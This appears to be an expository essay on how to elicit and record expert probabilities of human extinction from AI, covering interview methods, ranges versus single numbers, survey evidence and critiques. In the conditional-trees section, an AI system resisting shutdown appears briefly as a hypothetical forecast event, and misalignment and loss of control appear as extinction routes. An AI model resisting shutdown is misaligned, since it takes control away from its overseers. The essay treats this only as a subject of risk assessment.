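Motivating deals with the expert's reasons for shading the answer. A sales manager, for instance, may give a low forecast because he will look good if sales exceed it. The interviewer discusses such incentives openly and explains that a probability is not a commitment. In an interview about extinction, a researcher whose funding depends on public concern about AI has a reason to give a high number, while an employee of an AI company may have a reason to give a low one. Both may worry about headlines. The interviewer can offer anonymity, but often she can only note the incentive.

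Structuring removes ambiguity about the event. Staël von Holstein and Matheson use a clairvoyant test, which a question passes if someone who knew the future could answer it without asking what it meant. "Doom" fails this test. "No human being is alive at the end of 2100, and AI systems caused this" comes much closer to passing, though the clairvoyant might still ask whether a virus that people designed using AI would count, or whether descendants who have merged with machines are human beings.

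Conditioning counters biases in judging probability. People tend to overestimate the probability of an event if it comes easily to mind because it would be disastrous, or if somebody has told them a coherent story about it. The interviewer therefore asks the expert to look back from an imagined future and explain how a surprising outcome came about. For extinction, she should ask for two such histories, one that ends in extinction and one in which humanity is alive in 2101 alongside very powerful AI. An expert who can tell only one of them fluently may be judging the quality of the story rather than its probability. The interviewer also asks about similar cases, so that the expert doesn't rely only on the details of this one. Staël von Holstein and Matheson admit that relevant cases are hard to find for long-term forecasts, so asking about them may achieve little for extinction.

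The group's favourite tool for encoding, the step that produces the number, was a probability wheel, a disc with an orange and a blue sector and a fixed pointer. The interviewer asks which is more likely, the event or the pointer ending up on orange. She starts with an orange sector that is obviously too small, then tries one that is obviously too large, and adjusts it until the expert finds the two equally likely. *A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* reports an experiment on quantities in which participants did slightly but consistently better when they judged the probability of a fixed value than when they had to find a value to match a fixed wheel. That is encouraging for questions about extinction, where the event is fixed and only its probability can vary.

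The probability wheel is unsuitable for very small probabilities, because people can't easily tell very small sectors apart. Staël von Holstein and Matheson recommend it for probabilities between 10% and 90%. For rare events, they suggest comparisons with events whose probability can be calculated, such as ten heads in a row with a fair coin (about 1 in 1,000) or picking one particular square at random from a chart of a million.

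Verifying tests whether the expert believes the result. When the question is about a quantity, the interviewer plots each answer as a point on a curve. She hides the curve at first, so that the expert doesn't adjust later answers to fit it, and afterwards explains what it implies. A question about extinction by 2100 gives only one point, so there is no curve to check, but the interviewer can create one by also asking about 2040 and 2060. The probability for 2060 can't be higher than the one for 2100. If all three probabilities are the same, the expert may have ignored the deadline, which is another common bias, or may think the danger will be over by 2040.

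In *Comparing in-person and online modes of expert elicitation* (2019), Cruickshank, Baker and colleagues took 39 students through the five phases, using pie charts instead of the wheel. The students judged everyday quantities such as the wait for a library elevator. Some changed their answers when the interviewer asked for their reasons or for scenarios they had overlooked, so their first answers were evidently not settled beliefs.

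### From "1–10%" to 1 in 30

In an invented example, a researcher says that her probability of extinction from AI is "1–10%". The interviewer asks, "Does that include futures in which some people survive but AI systems run everything?" She says that it does. He asks her to count only futures in which AI has caused the death of every human being by the end of 2100, whether or not people directed it. He also asks her to allow for whatever she expects governments and companies to do, and for the opinions of informed people who disagree with her. She replies, "The top end feels a bit high now, but I'd still say 1 to 10."

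He then asks about the low end of her range, "What would have to be true for 1% to be right?" She answers that today's methods of correcting an AI system's goals would have to keep working as the systems became more capable. "Then I'd only worry about misuse and freak accidents." He asks the same about 10%. "The methods stop working, and the companies notice too late." Each end of her range therefore corresponds to a different scenario. He could ask now how likely each scenario is, but he saves that question for later as a check.

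"Imagine a bag of 100 balls, and only one is red," the interviewer says. "I take one out without looking. Which is more likely, that I get the red ball or that AI causes human extinction by the end of 2100?" The interviewee says, "Extinction, though I don't enjoy saying it." He changes the bag to ten balls with one red, and she answers at once that the red ball is more likely. With one red ball in 30, she hesitates and says, "I can't say that either is more likely." He also tries one red ball in 20, where she picks the red ball, and one in 50, where she picks extinction.

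He reads the result back. "So you find extinction by 2100 about as likely as drawing the one red ball out of 30. That's a little over 3%, and it means you're almost 97% confident that it won't happen. Is that what you think?" The 97% bothers her. "It sounds very sure." After some thought, she decides that extinction would surprise her about as much as rolling a double six, which has a 1 in 36 chance, so she keeps her answer.

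Finally, he returns to the two scenarios and asks how likely it is that the correction methods will keep working. She says three in four. That gives 0.75 × 1% + 0.25 × 10% = 3.25%, close to the 3.3% from the bag. If she had said one in two, the result would have been 5.5%, and he would have asked her which answer she wanted to change. He writes down 3%, along with her original range, the two scenarios and their weights.

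### Why the comparison offers no prize

In Staël von Holstein and Matheson's sample interview, the expert can win a hypothetical $1,000 either on the wheel or on a product's sales. The prize makes the comparison vivid, but the method fails for extinction. If the researcher can win $1,000 either when the red ball comes out or when AI causes human extinction, she should choose the ball even if its chance is one in a million, because nobody would be alive to spend the money from the other bet. An interviewer who inferred her probability of extinction from her choices would conclude that it was practically zero.

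Reversing the bet doesn't help. Suppose one ticket pays if humanity survives and the other pays if the ball is not red. She can use the money only if she is alive, and in that case the survival ticket always pays, while the ball ticket pays 29 times in 30. She should prefer the survival ticket no matter how many balls are in the bag, so her probability of extinction would again appear to be zero. Howard's black pill has a related feature, since a person who takes it and dies can't enjoy the payment.

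Asking "which is likelier?" involves no money, so the answer doesn't depend on whether anybody could spend it. But the researcher gets no reward for answering honestly or carefully. She also has to separate how likely extinction is from how much she dreads it. If she picks extinction over the red ball because it would be much worse, the interviewer has to explain the question again.

### Splitting the question into steps

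Staël von Holstein and Matheson report that, for rare events, modeling a sequence of more likely events generally worked better than asking for the small probability directly. A researcher might put 80% on AI far surpassing human abilities by 2100. Given that, she puts 30% on some of these systems pursuing goals that conflict with human survival. Given both, she puts 40% on people failing to correct them, and given all three, 35% on everybody dying by 2100. The product is 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.35, or about 3.4%.

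Multiplying the probabilities also multiplies their errors. If each of her four figures were a fifth higher (96%, 36%, 48% and 42%), the product would more than double, to about 7.0%, although none of the new figures looks unreasonable next to the old one. Errors in opposite directions partly cancel, but a person who leans towards pessimism or optimism will probably do so at every step. The researcher must also remember to assume, at each step, that the earlier ones have happened. A world in which AI systems already have dangerous goals is probably one in which people are bad at correcting them, so her usual opinion of people's competence may be too high for the third step.

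A chain also covers only one route to extinction. Hilton attributes about half of existential risk from AI to misalignment, so an interviewer who only multiplied out a chain like this one might miss the other half.

The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this omission by using a branching structure. Its *Conditional Trees* (2024) describes interviews in which experts named earlier events that would change their probability of extinction from AI by 2100. Each event becomes a fork in a tree, and each later question is conditional on the outcomes before it. For example, a forecaster might give a 20% probability that an AI system will successfully resist shutdown outside a laboratory by 2030. If her probability of extinction is 8% when that happens and 2% when it doesn't, her overall probability must be 0.2 × 8% + 0.8 × 2% = 3.2%. If she had earlier said 6%, the interviewer could show her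 the mismatch.

Both branches count towards the total, so the tree includes extinction by routes that have nothing to do with the incident. An error also changes the total less at a single fork than in a chain. Raising the 8% to 10% moves the total only to 3.6%. Larger trees lose some of this advantage because each path multiplies more probabilities, and five levels of yes-or-no questions already produce 32 paths. The institute built its trees mainly to find informative questions, rather than to calculate a probability of extinction. One benefit is that people can eventually score the forecasts for 2030, though the score will measure how well the forecaster foresaw the incident, not whether 8% was the right probability of extinction after it.

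### Does the procedure manufacture the number?

Critics of pressing can object that the researcher in the invented interview didn't believe the probability was 3% until the interviewer led her to that number. On the odds scale, 1 in 30 lies almost exactly midway between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10. Somebody whose opinion was no more definite than "1–10%" might have said "I can't say that either is likelier" about any bag between those two. The number would then depend on which bag the interviewer happened to try. Staël von Holstein and Matheson themselves warn that any value the interviewer mentions can become an anchor, especially for people who feel very uncertain. They also define bias as a gap between what the expert says and what she really believes, so if she has no definite belief, the interviewer has nothing to compare her answer with.

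Defenders of the procedure can answer that reading the answer back and asking again would expose a manufactured number. If every chance between 1% and 10% had seemed the same to the researcher, she couldn't have chosen when the bag held 20 balls or when it held 50, but she did both times. If she had also been unable to choose at 20 and 50, the interviewer could have looked in both directions for the points where she could choose again, and reported a range.

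A harder test is to repeat the comparison on another day from a different starting point, such as one red ball in 1,000 or one in three. If her answer moves with the starting point, much of it came from the interviewer. Repeating the question in the same interview is a weaker test, because she can easily remember a single number and stick to it. Rohin Shah thought he might have said 80% or 95% instead of 90% at another time of day, and one session can't reveal that much variation.

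The manual's sample interview, a close simulation of a real one, shows how such checks can help and how they can go wrong. A marketing employee first gives a 1 in 10 chance that yearly sales will exceed 3,000 units. Later, using the wheel, he gives only 5% for sales above 2,500. These answers are inconsistent, because any sales above 3,000 are also above 2,500. The interviewer notices this because he has plotted both answers. But before asking the employee to choose again, he says that early answers of this kind are unreliable and that the later one probably reflects the employee's belief better. The employee then revises the first answer. The check revealed a real inconsistency, but we can't tell whether the employee resolved it by thinking again or by taking the hint. The interviewer could have avoided this doubt by showing him both answers without comment and asking which one he wanted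 to change.

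## The case for recording the range

### Numbers that claim more than the evidence supports

People who defend ranges think an interviewer who turns "1–10%" into "3%" may be recording a belief the expert doesn't hold. In *Imprecision and Indeterminacy in Probability Judgment*, the philosopher Levi (1985) argues that someone who won't give a single number isn't necessarily unclear about her own opinion. She may have reached "a very clear and cool judgment" that a definite number "would be unwarranted and arbitrary" on her evidence.

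The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) collects similar statements. Mark Kaplan complains that people who assign an exact probability to every hypothesis are "not giving evidence its due". Scott Sturgeon holds that "evidential imprecision begets attitudinal imprecision", meaning that vague evidence should produce a vague belief. Some philosophers accept a weaker claim. Schoenfield, for instance, argues that evidence always supports an exact probability, but that people with limited powers of reasoning don't have to find it. Even this weaker claim would be enough reason for an interviewer to record a range, because experts' powers of reasoning are limited too.

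A single probability doesn't show how much evidence supports it. Suppose one coin has come up heads in 50 of 100 tosses, and another, which may be heavily weighted to one side, has never been tossed. A person who has to give a single number for each will probably say 50% for heads both times, although she knows a good deal about the first coin and nothing about the second. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this difference the weight of the evidence. She could express it with ranges, by giving 50% for the first coin and 0–100% for the second.

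Defenders of single numbers reply that the difference appears in how much new evidence changes each probability. If the person starts by treating every possible weighting of a coin as equally likely, one more toss that lands heads raises her probability of heads on the next toss from 50% to about 50.5% for the first coin and to about 67% for the second. An interviewer who accepts this reply could record one number and ask what would change it.

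But the reply needs a starting point. For a coin toss, 50% is a natural one because the coin has two sides. In an example from Elga, a stranger pulls a tube of toothpaste, a live jellyfish and a smaller tube of toothpaste out of a bag. The probability that the next object will be toothpaste has no obvious starting point, though Elga argues that a rational person still has a single number for it. Extinction is more like the bag than the coin, because it has no set of evenly matched alternatives to start from and because experts disagree about which past events it resembles.

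### A committee of probabilities

In the theory of imprecise probability, a set of probabilities represents a person's belief when no single probability fits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares the set to a committee whose members each have an exact opinion. The person believes whatever all the members agree on. If her range for extinction is 1–10%, she believes that it is less likely than survival and more likely than ten heads in a row with a fair coin (about 0.1%). She has no opinion on whether it is more likely than rolling a double six (about 2.8%), because the members disagree.

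An interviewer can test whether an expert finds two things equally likely or has no opinion about which is likelier. The researcher in the invented interview couldn't choose between extinction and drawing the one red ball out of 30, and the interviewer took this to mean that she found them equally likely. He could have checked by offering her one red ball in 25, which she should have chosen if he was right. If she still couldn't choose, she was undecided, and 1 in 30 was only where he happened to stop. Since she did choose at 20 balls and at 50, the range over which she was undecided could not have been wider than 2–5%. Recording that range would have been better than recording either "3%" or "1–10%".

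Levi distinguishes this kind of belief from another that can be reported as the same range. He calls a belief imprecise if a person has an exact probability but can't examine her own mind well enough to say what it is. He compares such a mind to a black box with one number inside, and the range lists guesses about that number. He calls a belief indeterminate if the box contains several numbers and she regards each of them as an acceptable basis for a decision. Most later writers use "imprecise probability" for this second kind as well.

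An example from Daniel Ellsberg shows that having a range of probabilities can lead to different choices than having a single number. An urn holds 30 red balls and 60 others, which are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Many people would rather bet $100 on red than on black, and many of them would also rather bet on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". No single probability for black fits both choices, because the first requires red to be more likely than black and the second requires the reverse. Someone who has a single probability for black, even an unstated one, is therefore making a mistake by choosing this way. But if any probability from 0 to 2/3 is acceptable for black, Levi finds both choices reasonable, since each is best according to some acceptable probability. The evidence from such choices is disputed, because some experiments suggest that the pattern is less common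 than researchers usually assume, and people who make these choices may simply suspect that whoever offers the bet has rigged the urn.

Exact judgements can also produce a range. Suppose a researcher puts 60% on some AI systems having dangerous goals and 70% on people being slow to correct failures, but has no idea how the two are related. The probability that both happen is then at least 60% + 70% − 100% = 30%, and at most 60%. An interviewer who multiplies the two figures to get 42% is assuming that the events are independent, an assumption the researcher never made.

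### Learning from a wide range

One standard objection is that people with very wide ranges can't learn. Suppose someone starts at 0–100% and finds evidence that is ten times as likely if AI will cause extinction as if it won't. Under the theory, each member of her committee holds one probability from the range, and if they all agree on how strong the evidence is, each multiplies the odds of extinction by ten. The member at 1% moves to about 9%, but another moves from about 0.1% to 1%. The same happens everywhere on the scale, so the range is still 0–100%. Philosophers call this belief inertia.

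A range of 1–10% doesn't have this problem. The same evidence would move it to about 9–53%, and equally strong evidence in the other direction would move it to about 0.1–1.1%. In each case the odds at the top remain 11 times the odds at the bottom, so this kind of evidence shifts the researcher's range without narrowing it on the odds scale. An interviewer who returns after a year of new findings therefore shouldn't assume that a range of similar width on that scale means the researcher has ignored them.

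The statistician Peter Walley, whose 1991 book established the term "imprecise probability", was not troubled by inertia. He thought that 0–100% was a trivial model of complete ignorance, and that only slightly narrower ranges could lead to reasonable conclusions. *How to be an imprecise impermissivist* (Bradley 2022) also argues that inertia is not a problem for a large class of imprecise beliefs.

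Experts still need a way to choose the ends of a range. The usual rule, as Vallinder describes it in *Imprecise Bayesianism and Global Belief Inertia*, is to include every probability that is in some sense compatible with the evidence. If the evidence about extinction rules out very little, this rule gives a range close to 0–100%, and inertia returns. If the expert uses her own judgement to narrow the range to 1–10%, its ends no longer depend only on the evidence. *Evidentialism, Inertia, and Imprecise Probability* presents this as a dilemma for people who favour ranges because they want beliefs to reflect only evidence.

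An expert who gives a range of 1% to 10% because she finds 3% arbitrary should be able to explain why 1% and 10% are less arbitrary. The interviewer can ask her why 0.5% would be too low and 15% too high. She may have good answers. For example, she may think that AI is more dangerous than any natural hazard, whose yearly risk she can bound from how long humans have survived, and that many separate things would have to go wrong for AI to cause extinction. If she has no answers, her range is as arbitrary as the single number she refused to give.

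Ranges are also hard to score. Mayo-Wilson and Wheeler (2016), in *Scoring Imprecise Credences*, use a theorem showing that no strictly proper scoring rule exists for imprecise probabilities, meaning that no formula guarantees an honest range a better expected score than every other answer. This is a serious drawback in a forecasting tournament, but a much smaller one for extinction, where nobody can usefully score single numbers either.

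### When the threshold falls inside the range

The other standard objection concerns decisions. Suppose again that a government is considering a measure that would cut the probability of extinction by a tenth, and that an expert has put that probability at 1–10%. The measure would lower the probability by 0.1 to 1 percentage points.

Suppose the range is 1% to 10%, and the government is considering a measure that would cut the risk by a tenth. If a reduction of 0.05 percentage points is enough to justify the cost, the government should adopt the measure whenever the probability is above 0.5%. The whole range is above that threshold, so the government can adopt it. If the cost is only justified by a reduction of 2 points, the threshold is 20%, the whole range is below it, and the government can reject the measure. A single number from within the range would have led to the same decision in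 both cases. But if the measure has to remove 0.5 points, the threshold is 5%. The measure is then worthwhile at 10% but not at 1%, so the range doesn't settle whether to adopt it.

Defenders of ranges have proposed several rules for such cases. In *Imprecise and Indeterminate Probabilities*, Levi (1999) proposes that an option is acceptable only if it is best under at least one of the person's probabilities. Adopting the measure is best at 10% and rejecting it is best at 1%, so the government may do either. Levi lets it choose between them by a further test, such as comparing worst cases.

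Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari (2019), in *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?*, a study of older Americans' beliefs about dementia, work out two more definite rules for a person who is deciding whether to buy insurance. Both can be applied here:

- **Worst case.** The government compares the options at 10%. With the measure, it faces a 9% risk plus a cost it values at 0.5 points, or 9.5 in total. Without it, it faces 10, so it adopts the measure.
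- **Largest regret.** If the government adopts the measure and the right probability was 1%, it has paid 0.5 points to remove 0.1 and loses 0.4. If it rejects the measure and the right probability was 10%, it has missed a reduction of 1 point that would have cost 0.5, and loses 0.5. It adopts the measure because 0.4 is the smaller loss.

If the cost were 0.6 points instead, the rules would give different results. The worst-case rule would still favour the measure (9.6 against 10), but the largest regret would be lower for rejecting it (0.4) than for adopting it (0.5). A government given a range must therefore also choose which rule to follow, and the expert's knowledge of AI doesn't help with that choice.

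The rules also differ over when a person may refuse to act. Levi describes two bets on a claim. One wins $55 if the claim is true and loses $45 if it is false. The other wins $55 if the claim is false and loses $45 if it is true. Whatever probability a person gives the claim, at least one of the bets has an expected gain of $5 or more, so refusing both is never the best option and Levi forbids it. Walley's rule permits refusing both if the person's range is 0–100%, because neither bet is better than refusing at every probability in that range.

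Elga's objection to ranges involved two bets offered one after the other. He originally claimed that no rule for making decisions with ranges could forbid a person from refusing both. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he has since acknowledged in an erratum that one kind of rule does forbid it. Critics of that kind of rule say it has counterintuitive results in other decisions.

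Critics of ranges regard this as paralysis. Defenders answer that the expert's evidence doesn't settle the choice at 5%, and that the government should know this. If an interviewer had pressed her until she said 3%, officials would have rejected the measure, apparently on her authority, even though she was no more willing to say 3% than 6%. This answer is convincing, but it defends only ranges that express this kind of belief, and many don't.

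### Five meanings of "1–10%"

An interviewee who gives a range may mean any of at least five things by it. The interviewer can start with an open question, "What does the range stand for?", and then ask the more specific ones below.

| What she means | Follow-up question | What to record |
|---|---|---|
| No single probability fits her belief | "If I made the red ball slightly more likely, could you choose then?" (She can't.) | The range as her belief, with no number inside it singled out |
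| She has a number and is rounding | "Did you have one number in mind?" | The number, marked as approximate |
| She is guessing where further thought would lead | "If you worked on this for a week, would you expect to settle on one number?" | Her present number, if she has one, and the range as a forecast of her later answer |
| Her answer depends on a condition or a definition | "What would have to be true, or what would have to count as extinction, for 1% to be right? And for 10%?" | A separate number for each condition or definition |
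| She doesn't want to be quoted | "Would you answer differently if I didn't publish your name or the number?" | Her private answer on the terms she agrees to, and "withheld" in the published version if she refuses |

It makes sense to ask about conditions and definitions first, because a range that comes from either may disappear once the question is clear. But the interviewer should treat them differently. Suppose an expert says 1% if today's methods of correcting AI systems keep working and 10% if they fail. If she can also say how likely each case is, the interviewer can combine the two numbers into one. But if she says 1% for the death of every human being and 10% for any permanent loss of control, she has answered two different questions, and an average of her answers would be the probability of neither event. Some experts will have a number for each condition but no idea how likely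 the conditions are. The interviewer should then record the range together with the two conditions, because no single overall probability fits.

It is hardest to tell whether no single number fits an expert's belief or she just hasn't found the number yet. Levi distinguishes these cases as several numbers in the black box and one unknown number, and the expert may not know which applies to her. Asking her again later can help. If she comes back after a week with 4%, she was probably still working the answer out. If she has reread the main arguments and still says 1–10%, the evidence for an imprecise belief is stronger. Rohin Shah remarked that he might have said 80% or 95% on another occasion. An interviewer should record that as variation in his answers, not as a range of probabilities he considered acceptable.

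Reluctance to be quoted is the most harmful reason for giving a range if nobody detects it. An employee who privately believes 30% might say "1–10%" because her company would dislike the higher figure. Ranges given for other reasons honestly reflect the expert's opinion in some way, but this one may not even contain it. The interviewer should ask about this in private, preferably near the end, when she knows what else will appear under her name. If she refuses to give a number, he must accept that and record "Declined to give a number for publication", which is less informative than a range but true.

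### What happened when a survey offered ranges

Giustinelli and colleagues tested a sequence of follow-up questions on a large scale by adding a short set of questions to the 2016 round of the US Health and Retirement Study, a long-running survey of Americans aged 50 and over. A random subsample of 1,293 people took part, none of whom lived in a nursing home or had a diagnosis of dementia. The researchers dropped 38 people whose answers were illogical, leaving 1,255 in the analysis.

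After asking about long-term care, the interviewer asked for the percent chance that the participant would someday develop dementia. If participants gave a number, the interviewer asked whether it was exact or whether they were rounding or approximating. Those who said it was exact got no further questions about it. The others had to answer again without rounding, but could give a range if they felt uncertain. The interviewer gave "less than 20 percent", "between 30 and 40 percent" and "greater than 80 percent" as examples. Participants who first answered with a range then had to give a single number, and those who said they didn't know because they felt uncertain could give a range instead.

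About 35% said their first number was exact. Another 14% had rounded, but gave a single number again on a second try. The researchers classified 46.5% as holding imprecise probabilities, including 6.5% who immediately answered the dementia question with a range, perhaps because the follow-ups on long-term care had introduced that option. They could not classify the remaining 4%. A standard survey question would have collected a single number from most of these people, without showing that nearly half of them had a less definite probability in mind.

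The median range was 20 percentage points wide. At least a tenth of the ranges were no wider than 10 points, and at least a tenth were 80 points or wider. People who first answered 50% were hardly more likely than others to give a range afterwards (48%), which counts against the common suspicion that "50%" usually means "I have no idea". Imprecision was not significantly linked to measured cognitive ability, so the ranges probably didn't just reflect trouble with numbers.

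Of the 442 people who gave a number and then a range, 31% gave a range that excluded their own first number. For about 15%, the first number was more than 10 points outside the range. Giustinelli and colleagues assume that the later answer reflects the person's true belief and that the first was quick and careless. If they are right, an interviewer who stops at the first number will often record a number the person would soon abandon.

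Another possible explanation is that some people picked the nearest example in the question. The study's tables show that 120 people gave 0–20%, 63 gave 30–40% and ten gave 80–100%. These are the question's three examples, with "less than 20 percent" counted as 0–20%, and they make up 193 of the 442 ranges, or 44%. Some of these people may really have held those beliefs. But those who chose 0–20% had first given numbers that averaged about 21%, just above the top of the range. We can't tell from the study how many ranges would have excluded the first number if the interviewer had offered no examples. An interviewer who asks an AI researcher about extinction can avoid this problem by letting the researcher supply both ends of the range.

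The 78 people who gave a range first and a single number second were much more consistent, with over 90% naming a number inside their range. This may be because they had thought about the ends of the range before choosing a number. But they had also volunteered a range, so they may have already differed from the rest. The result makes it reasonable to ask for the range first, but it doesn't prove that the order makes the difference.

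Another part of the study supports asking experts for probabilities under stated assumptions. The same participants judged how likely they were to buy insurance for long-term care or to enter a nursing home, and their answers were about as imprecise as those on dementia. When they judged the same events again, assuming they knew for certain whether they would develop dementia, the share with imprecise probabilities fell to between 17% and 27%, depending on the event and the assumption. The researchers called these figures preliminary, but the published version, *Precise or Imprecise Probabilities?* (Giustinelli, Manski and Molinari, 2022), also reports a substantial fall. Much of the imprecision therefore came from not knowing whether they would develop dementia. An expert's range for extinction may likewise narrow when the interviewer tells her to assume, say, that nobody solves the problem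 of correcting AI systems' goals.

The participants were older members of the general public who were judging their own futures, and they were not experts on dementia or the survey's other topics. Medical studies put the lifetime risk of dementia at roughly 14–37% for various groups, so better-informed participants could have started from a statistic, which nobody can do for extinction. AI researchers have more practice with probabilities but much less relevant data, and the study can't show which of these differences would matter more. It does show that a few short questions can reveal imprecision in people with no special training. There is no obvious reason they would be harder to use with experts.

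### Asking for a range around a best guess

An interviewer can also ask for a number and a range together. Speirs-Bridge and co-authors devised a four-step question to do this. The expert gives the lowest value she thinks plausible, then the highest, then her best guess, and finally her confidence that the true value lies between the lowest and the highest. She considers both extremes before she settles on a best guess, and she can choose a range she finds natural instead of working out where a 90% range would end.

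Recording a range suits unknown quantities. For example, a researcher might estimate that machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people in 20 years, with a range of 8 to 60 years and 70% confidence that the range contains the true number. When machines reach that point, we will be able to check whether her range was right.

For extinction, she might answer 1%, 10% and 3%. The fourth step is then a problem, because no later event will reveal a "true value" between 1% and 10%. If she still says she is 80% confident, her confidence must be about something else, such as the answer she would reach after more thought.

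*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (Kauk, 2026) has the same difficulty. In November 2026 Kauk put the AI researchers' survey question to language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots. His prompt asked for a best estimate and for two bounds such that "you are 90% confident the probability lies between them". The wording is short and gives both bounds the same stated meaning, unlike a bare "1–10%". But it doesn't explain what "the probability" is, if not the best estimate just given.

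An interviewer can fix the wording by asking about something the expert can be right or wrong about: "How confident are you that your answer would still be between 1% and 10% after a week of going through the arguments?" A week later, he can ask her again and see whether her new answer falls inside the range. He also has to say whether "best guess" means the answer she is most likely to reach or the probability she holds today, because the two can differ. Suppose she expects to end at 1% with probability 20%, at 3% with probability 60%, and at 10% with probability 20%. Her most likely later answer is 3%, but the average is 0.2 × 1% + 0.6 × 3% + 0.2 × 10% = 4%. If she trusts her future reasoning, 4% should be her probability of extinction now.

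## The case against asking for a number

### Past cases, theory and forecasting records

In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments shouldn't rely on anybody's probability of extinction from AI. Their reasons apply to ranges as much as to single numbers. They consider three ways a forecaster could justify a probability to a sceptic: similar past cases, a theory of how the event comes about, or her own judgement, backed by a record of good forecasts. They think all three fail for extinction from AI.

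Insurers estimate a driver's risk of an accident from the records of similar drivers, called the reference class. Choosing the class always takes some judgement, but for drivers the choice might change the estimate by only about 20%. For extinction from AI, people have proposed the extinction of animal species, the Industrial Revolution and accidents that caused mass deaths as reference classes. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that none of these shows whether anyone can build superintelligent AI or would lose control of it, which is what forecasters are most unsure about.

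A theory can help scientists estimate the probability of an event that nobody has observed. Nobody has observed an asteroid impact big enough to cause a global catastrophe, but scientists can estimate the frequency of large impacts from the thousands of small ones they have observed. They can also calculate how much energy an impact would need to throw up enough dust to ruin agriculture worldwide. The danger from AI depends on technical progress and on how people govern it, and nobody has a comparable model of either. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of dangers from AI, also acknowledges that there is no standard method for calculating the probability of this danger.

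Estimates of the probability of extinction from AI rest on judgement, and judgements differ widely. In late 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a months-long tournament in which AI experts and superforecasters tried to persuade each other about extinction risks. The AI experts' median probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3%, and the middle half of their answers ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The superforecasters' median was 0.38%. Some of these people may have reasoned much better than others, but a government would need to know which of them did.

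Narayanan and Kapoor argue that forecasters' past scores can't show whether their extinction estimates are reliable. Skill at other questions may not carry over to extinction. Scores also change very little when a forecaster overestimates the probability of rare events. They imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of every event. One reports it exactly, while the other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. With the Brier score, it would take on the order of a trillion forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better average.

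The number is so large because the two forecasters predict different events, so luck outweighs the tiny difference in skill. If they forecast the same events, roughly 100,000 events would be enough, or roughly 1,000 if every event had a true probability below 1%. Even 1,000 is a lot, since the data from the Good Judgment Project cover only 380 questions. The exaggeration is therefore very hard to detect, but Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to claim that it is undetectable.

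Better wording can't fix any of these three problems, so this is an argument against using numbers at all, at least as a basis for policy. Narayanan and Kapoor don't object to forecasting extinction as academic work, and they largely agree with Scott Alexander's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, which defends giving probabilities to one-off events. They want forecasters to explain their process and evidence, and they think policymakers should ignore surveys that only present aggregate numbers. An interview that records an expert's reasons provides much of what they want, even if it also records a number.

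### Later statements and replies

Narayanan and Kapoor's argument rests partly on the view that a state shouldn't restrict people's freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They therefore put the burden of proof on people who use high estimates to justify restrictions, and they deliberately leave aside reasons forecasters might underestimate the risk. One commenter under the essay replied that if nobody can estimate the risk, Narayanan and Kapoor can't be confident in their claim that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and likely to increase the risk.

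Narayanan and Kapoor restated their case in 2025 in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight Institute, and added a distinction between two kinds of uncertainty. In early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The true chance was always close to 0% or 100%, and further measurements resolved the question. A 10% risk of nuclear war, by contrast, mostly reflects how unpredictable people and events are, and more observation would not remove much of that uncertainty. Narayanan and Kapoor put catastrophic misalignment in the same group as the asteroid, because the true risk may be zero and research could help show whether it is. If they are right, asking an expert which findings would settle the matter is more useful than asking for her current probability.

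Molly Hickman, who worked for the forecasting website Metaculus, defends numbers as a way to expose the reasoning behind a disagreement. In *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment*, Hickman (2024) imagines a sceptic who puts the probability of extinction from AI at 1 in a million. He sees a 1% chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and if it happened, he would raise his probability of extinction to 1 in 1,000. These numbers are inconsistent, because a 1% chance of the attack followed by a 1 in 1,000 chance of extinction gives 1 in 100,000, ten times his original total. The slip in her example helps her case, because nobody could have caught it if the sceptic had said only that extinction was "very unlikely" and that an attack would worry him more. But consistent numbers can still be far from the truth, so her argument doesn't answer the complaint that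 the numbers are unreliable.

### Objections to the question

AI Impacts invited roughly 20,000 researchers to take its 2023 survey. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined after reading the questions. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* reports his complaint that many of the questions took an "AI-doomer, existential-risk perspective". Some asked respondents to take for granted that people will eventually build machines that outperform humans at every task, an assumption that not every researcher accepts.

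An interviewer can deal with the assumption by first asking whether the expert thinks anyone will build such machines. If she doubts it, he can record her later answers as conditional on their being built. Dietterich's other complaint, that the survey focused on how much to worry instead of on careful analysis of risks, would apply equally if every answer were in words. His refusal is therefore evidence against the survey's choice of questions, not against asking for probabilities. Katja Grace of AI Impacts replied that existential risk deserves at least one survey, though not at the expense of everything else.

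*AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, part of the online material for the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, raises a different objection. A person can have a high P(doom) because she thinks the world can't prevent a catastrophe, or because she thinks it could but won't. Suppose two experts both say 50%. The first would say 50% whatever governments did. The second would say 5% if governments agreed to stop dangerous development and 55% if they didn't, and she gives an agreement a 10% chance. Her total is 0.1 × 5% + 0.9 × 55% = 50%. Their answers don't show that only the second expert thinks an agreement would help.

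This is an objection to asking for only one number. The online material itself suggests several probabilities, each assuming a different response by society. It also warns that a high P(doom) could become self-fulfilling if people mistake "won't" for "can't" and give up, but it offers no evidence that this has happened.

### An answer is not yet a conviction

Some people doubt that most AI researchers have a settled probability of extinction. A researcher who has never treated extinction as a real possibility may still say "5%" because somebody asked. Dietterich similarly doubts that most people who answer such surveys analyse the risk carefully.

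Some published answers look casual. In 2023 an interviewer gave his own P(doom) as more than 10% and less than 90%, and the alignment researcher Jan Leike replied that he would probably give the same range. The same year, Victoria Krakovna put her own chance of dying from AI before 2100 at "like 20 percent or something", which she said was off the top of her head. Both work on AI safety, so they had certainly thought about the danger, but they may not have worked out a probability for it.

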